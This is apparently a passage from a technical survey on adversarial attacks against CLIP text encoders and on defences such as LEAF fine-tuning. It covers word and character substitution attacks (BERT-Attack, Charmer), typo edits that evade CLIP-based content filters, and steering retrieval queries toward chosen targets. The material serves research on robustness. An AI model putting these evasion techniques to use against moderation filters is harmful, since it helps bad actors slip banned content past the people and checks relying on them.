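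Adversarial training can also bring an encoder's similarity scores closer to human judgement. In one test, people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others resembled it more. Ordinary CLIP matched their choice in 87.2% of cases, the FARE version in 90.6% and the TeCoA version in 92.3%. The perceptual-metrics study suggests that adversarial training suppresses faint patterns that mean nothing to people. But the pictures in this test differed in visible ways, such as pose, colour and the number of objects, so the result is little evidence of how these encoders handle badges or digits.

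Two captions that differ by one detail might have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which puts their embeddings 0.2 apart. If an attacker can move the image embedding by 0.15 in any direction, the right caption is guaranteed to stay ahead of the other only if its similarity score is more than 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 higher. Adversarial fine-tuning helps if it reduces the distance the attacker can move the embedding by a larger proportion than it reduces this lead. If both shrink in the same proportion, the embeddings look more stable but the ranking is just as easy to change. RoCOCO's one-word caption changes would be convenient for measuring these leads before and after fine-tuning.

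## Attacks on the text encoder and their remedies

Anyone who can write captions, product listings or search terms can attack the text encoder, even if the image encoder is robust. For example, a seller could misspell a banned product's name so that a filter built on CLIP misses it. Both the attacks and the defences differ from those for images.

### No small steps

Text has no equivalent of PGD's small steps because letters and words are discrete. An attacker can use gradients to find promising letters or words to change, but then has to try whole replacements and keep the one that does the most damage.

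Readers can also see every replacement, so the limit can't be invisibility. Instead, the altered text has to keep its meaning, which is hard to define and harder to check automatically. If a caption comes to describe something else, the encoder ought to move its embedding. (A hub text escapes this requirement, since it only has to match many pictures.)

### Changing a word

The best-known word attack comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and works in two steps:

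1. Hide each word in turn and measure how much the attacked model's score for the correct answer falls. The words that matter most go first.
2. Ask BERT which words would fit in that position, and try them until the attacked model makes a mistake.

The attack leaves the original word in BERT's input during the second step. If it masked "cat" in "I like the cat" instead, BERT might well predict "dog", which fits the sentence but changes its meaning.

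Replacing "story" with "plot" in a negative film review made a classifier label it positive, though a reader would still recognize it as negative. Across 1,000 film reviews, this word-replacement attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words. For retrieval, an attacker can choose the replacement that moves the caption's embedding furthest from its original position.

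Many substitutions change the meaning of a text more than "plot" does. Li, Ma and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts. People's accuracy fell only from 91% to 85% on film reviews, but from 90% to 70% on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts it analysed did not preserve the meaning. The problem is probably worse for captions, because one word in a ten-word caption carries far more of the meaning than one word in a long review.

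### Changing a character

Typos usually do less harm to meaning. The standard measure of their size is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing "grizzly" to "!rizzly" takes one edit, and a reader can still recognize the word. But changing "bear" to "beer" also takes one edit, so a small edit distance doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

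The number of possible altered captions grows quickly with the number of edits. A caption of 50 characters has 101 places to edit, counting the characters and the gaps around them. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that gives about 10,000 versions at one edit and about 100 million at two. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that shortens the search by first testing one trial character in every place and then trying the whole alphabet only in the most promising places. With 20 such places, it needs about 2,100 evaluations for the first edit.

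### LEAF

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, carried out the first adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), uses FARE's objective with captions in place of pictures. If $g_0$ is the original text encoder, $g_\theta$ the one being trained and $t_i$ a caption, LEAF solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{t_i'}\ \big\|g_0(t_i)-g_\theta(t_i')\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{\text{Lev}}(t_i,t_i')\le k,$$

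where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the edit distance and $k$ the number of edits allowed, normally one. As with FARE, the target is the original encoder's embedding, so the rest of the system can stay as it is. Training needs no images.

Charmer is too slow to run on every training batch, partly because its number of evaluations depends on caption length, which makes it awkward to process many captions together. LEAF's attack always uses 100 evaluations per caption. It first tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position where the space moves the embedding furthest from its target. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. A GPU can run each round in parallel for the whole batch.

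On CLIP ViT-B/32, attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds with LEAF, 15.2 with the fastest version of Charmer and 118.2 with the version that searches 20 places. After one pass through the training data, the encoders trained with these three attacks were about equally robust, with accuracies under attack of 59.8%, 60.2% and 60.2%.

Making one random edit per caption, with no search, gave about half of LEAF's improvement on news classification (9.9 of 18.7 points), so much of the benefit comes from showing the encoder typos of any kind.

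### Which edits to allow

LEAF also restricts the edits used in training. The basic rule is that an edit must not create a new English word. The program enforces this by accepting an edit only if it reduces the number of dictionary words in the caption, so "!rizzly" passes and "beer" doesn't. The filter can still accept edits that create words missing from the dictionary, such as "smurf".

Without this rule, training would pull "bear" and "beer" toward the same embedding, although they call for different pictures. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on a CLIP ViT-L/14 model that already had a FARE image encoder. Unrestricted training lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5% with one edit allowed, and to 53.3% with two. The embeddings of different class names had moved closer together. With the rule and one edit, ImageNet accuracy was 72.6%, but the model was slightly less resistant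 to typos, with 63.2% accuracy under attack on news texts compared with 66.3% for unrestricted training.

### Robust in one modality or both

The researchers trained text encoders from four models of increasing size: CLIP ViT-L/14 and the OpenCLIP versions ViT-H/14, ViT-g/14 and ViT-bigG/14. They trained each encoder for 30 passes over 80,000 captions on a single graphics card. They paired the first three with robust image encoders but lacked the computing power to train one for the largest.

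The main test used AG-News, which contains short news texts on four topics. One picture stood for each topic, and the model assigned each text to the picture with the closest embedding. With a FARE image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under a one-character Charmer attack from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in the detailed results). The next table shows every combination of encoders for ViT-L/14. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary inputs and the second is for inputs under attack. The attack budget is 2/255 for ImageNet pictures and one edit for news texts.

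| Robust encoders | ImageNet | AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% / 0.0% | 74.4% / 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% / 47.6% | 78.7% / 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% / 0.0% | 73.9% / 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% / 46.0% | 78.0% / 63.2% |

Only the model with two robust encoders resisted both attacks, and the two larger models showed the same pattern. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test attacks that alter a picture and its caption together, and they acknowledge that such attacks might still succeed.

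The protection is also partial. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, one edit reduced the accuracy of ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 from 71.2% to 6.8%, and the robust version still fell from 71.9% to 23.2%. On AG-News, the models without LEAF had almost no accuracy at four edits, while those with LEAF were more accurate at every edit distance up to five.

### Pushing a query toward a chosen sentence

In the retrieval test, Charmer altered 1,000 COCO queries to bring each one's embedding closer to that of an unrelated sentence. The researchers used three target sentences, about a pyramid, a man kicking a stray dog and teenagers vandalising a statue, and applied the ban on new English words. The table shows the share of queries that still retrieved the correct picture first, averaged over the targets. In each cell, the first figure is for the original model and the second is for the model with both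 encoders made robust.

| Model | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.1% / 48.7% | 37.3% / 45.1% | 30.7% / 40.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.6% / 56.8% | 47.8% / 53.0% | 39.3% / 49.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.6% / 56.0% | 47.9% / 52.3% | 37.5% / 48.7% |

With two edits, the robust models' recall was about 10 points higher on average. The loss on ordinary queries ranged from almost nothing for the smallest model to nearly five points for the largest.

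The attack aims to make a search return a chosen picture, such as a pyramid, for a query about something else. Recall measures only how often the search still returned the correct picture, so these figures don't show whether two typos are enough to control what a search returns.

An attack that only pushed the query away from its original meaning might do more damage. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran one on the ViT-L/14 text encoder used in the image generator Stable Diffusion. A single-character edit reduced the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered COCO captions to 0.56, and two edits reduced it to 0.33. With LEAF, the figures were 0.87 and 0.73. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test this version of the attack on retrieval.

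As a side effect, LEAF makes captions easier to reconstruct from their embeddings. In a test on 100 captions, the researchers recovered 46.4% of the words with the robust ViT-L/14 encoder and 34.4% with the original. They count this as a gain in interpretability, but it would also help someone who had stolen a database of embedded private texts.

### Rewording without an attacker

Real users shorten and rephrase their queries as well as mistyping them. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested how much this changes video search results. They altered 190 queries in various ways and compared the rankings before and after, searching about a million video frames with seven models, including LEAF's ViT-H/14.

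LEAF was among the most stable models, especially for typos and punctuation. But paraphrases, synonyms and queries shortened to keywords still changed its rankings considerably, as its training would suggest, since none of the training edits replaced one correct word with another. A model that used a large language model as its text encoder did somewhat better on paraphrases but poorly on shortened queries.

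Adding a full stop to a query changed the results more than one would expect from such a tiny shift in the embedding. The gallery has a million frames, so many neighbouring results probably have almost equal scores, and a small shift is enough to reorder them.

### Other remedies

Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the Charmer experiments as showing that attackers can easily get around spelling correction applied before the text reaches the encoder. Researchers once thought this correction would be enough to deal with typos.

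A stricter approach is certification, which proves that no allowed edit can change the answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) does this for text classifiers by proving that the correct class keeps the highest score for every text within $k$ edits, including those that no attack has tried. A comparable guarantee for retrieval would require proving that no other item in the gallery can overtake the correct one.

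Training on altered texts helps against word attacks too. In Li, Ma and colleagues' sentence-pair test, it raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 23.1%. Hauser and colleagues added similar examples to the training data and a post-processing step, which cut the success rate of leading attacks to below 5%. Both results are for classifiers. LEAF excludes word attacks because so many of them change the text's meaning, so there is still no CLIP text encoder robust to them.

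### Which encoder is weaker?

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, addresses this question. The researchers used Hateful Memes, a dataset of captioned pictures that a model must classify as hateful or not. They attacked each input with PGD and with FGSM, a simpler attack that takes one gradient step. They then retrained one encoder on attacked inputs while freezing the other. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the model flags.

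The paper concludes that images are consistently the weaker side, with F1 falling from 75.0 to 62.3 under PGD. Its own results don't support that ranking:

| Input attacked | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |

Text attacks did slightly more damage in both cases, but the differences are too small to matter. Against PGD on both inputs, retraining both encoders gave 71.39 and retraining the image encoder alone gave 71.76. Neither reached 75, although the abstract also attributes full recovery to retraining both encoders. Rashid and Rivas also rank images as more vulnerable than text, after attacking CLIP on Hateful Memes and a dataset of suspicious car parts.

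In retrieval, however, attacking the text can do more damage than attacking the image. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compares eight methods in image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K. Each method's average of recall at 1 and recall at 10 was between 60% and 74% under the 2/255 attack on the images, but only between 42% and 54% under BERT-Attack on the captions, though all eight methods had made only the image encoder robust.

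None of these comparisons can show which encoder is weaker, because pixel budgets and edit counts have no common scale. A budget of 2/255 allows a tiny change to every pixel value, while one edit allows a complete change to a single character. The workshop abstract also doesn't state which budgets were used.

Accuracy falls from its ordinary level toward zero as attacks are allowed more text edits or larger pixel changes. For almost any number of edits, some pixel budget therefore lowers accuracy by the same amount. A slightly larger budget makes the image encoder look weaker than the text encoder, and a slightly smaller one does the reverse.

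For the original ViT-L/14, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average squared embedding shift of 790 for images attacked at 2/255 and 83 for news texts with one unrestricted edit. These figures still depend on the two attack limits. They also depend on the typical lengths of the image and text embeddings, which weren't scaled to one.

A fairer test would set both limits by human judgement, such as the point where people start to notice a change or give a different answer. For a particular system, the better standard may be what its moderators would let through. They would probably allow a faint pattern in a photograph but might reject a listing for a "!rizzly".
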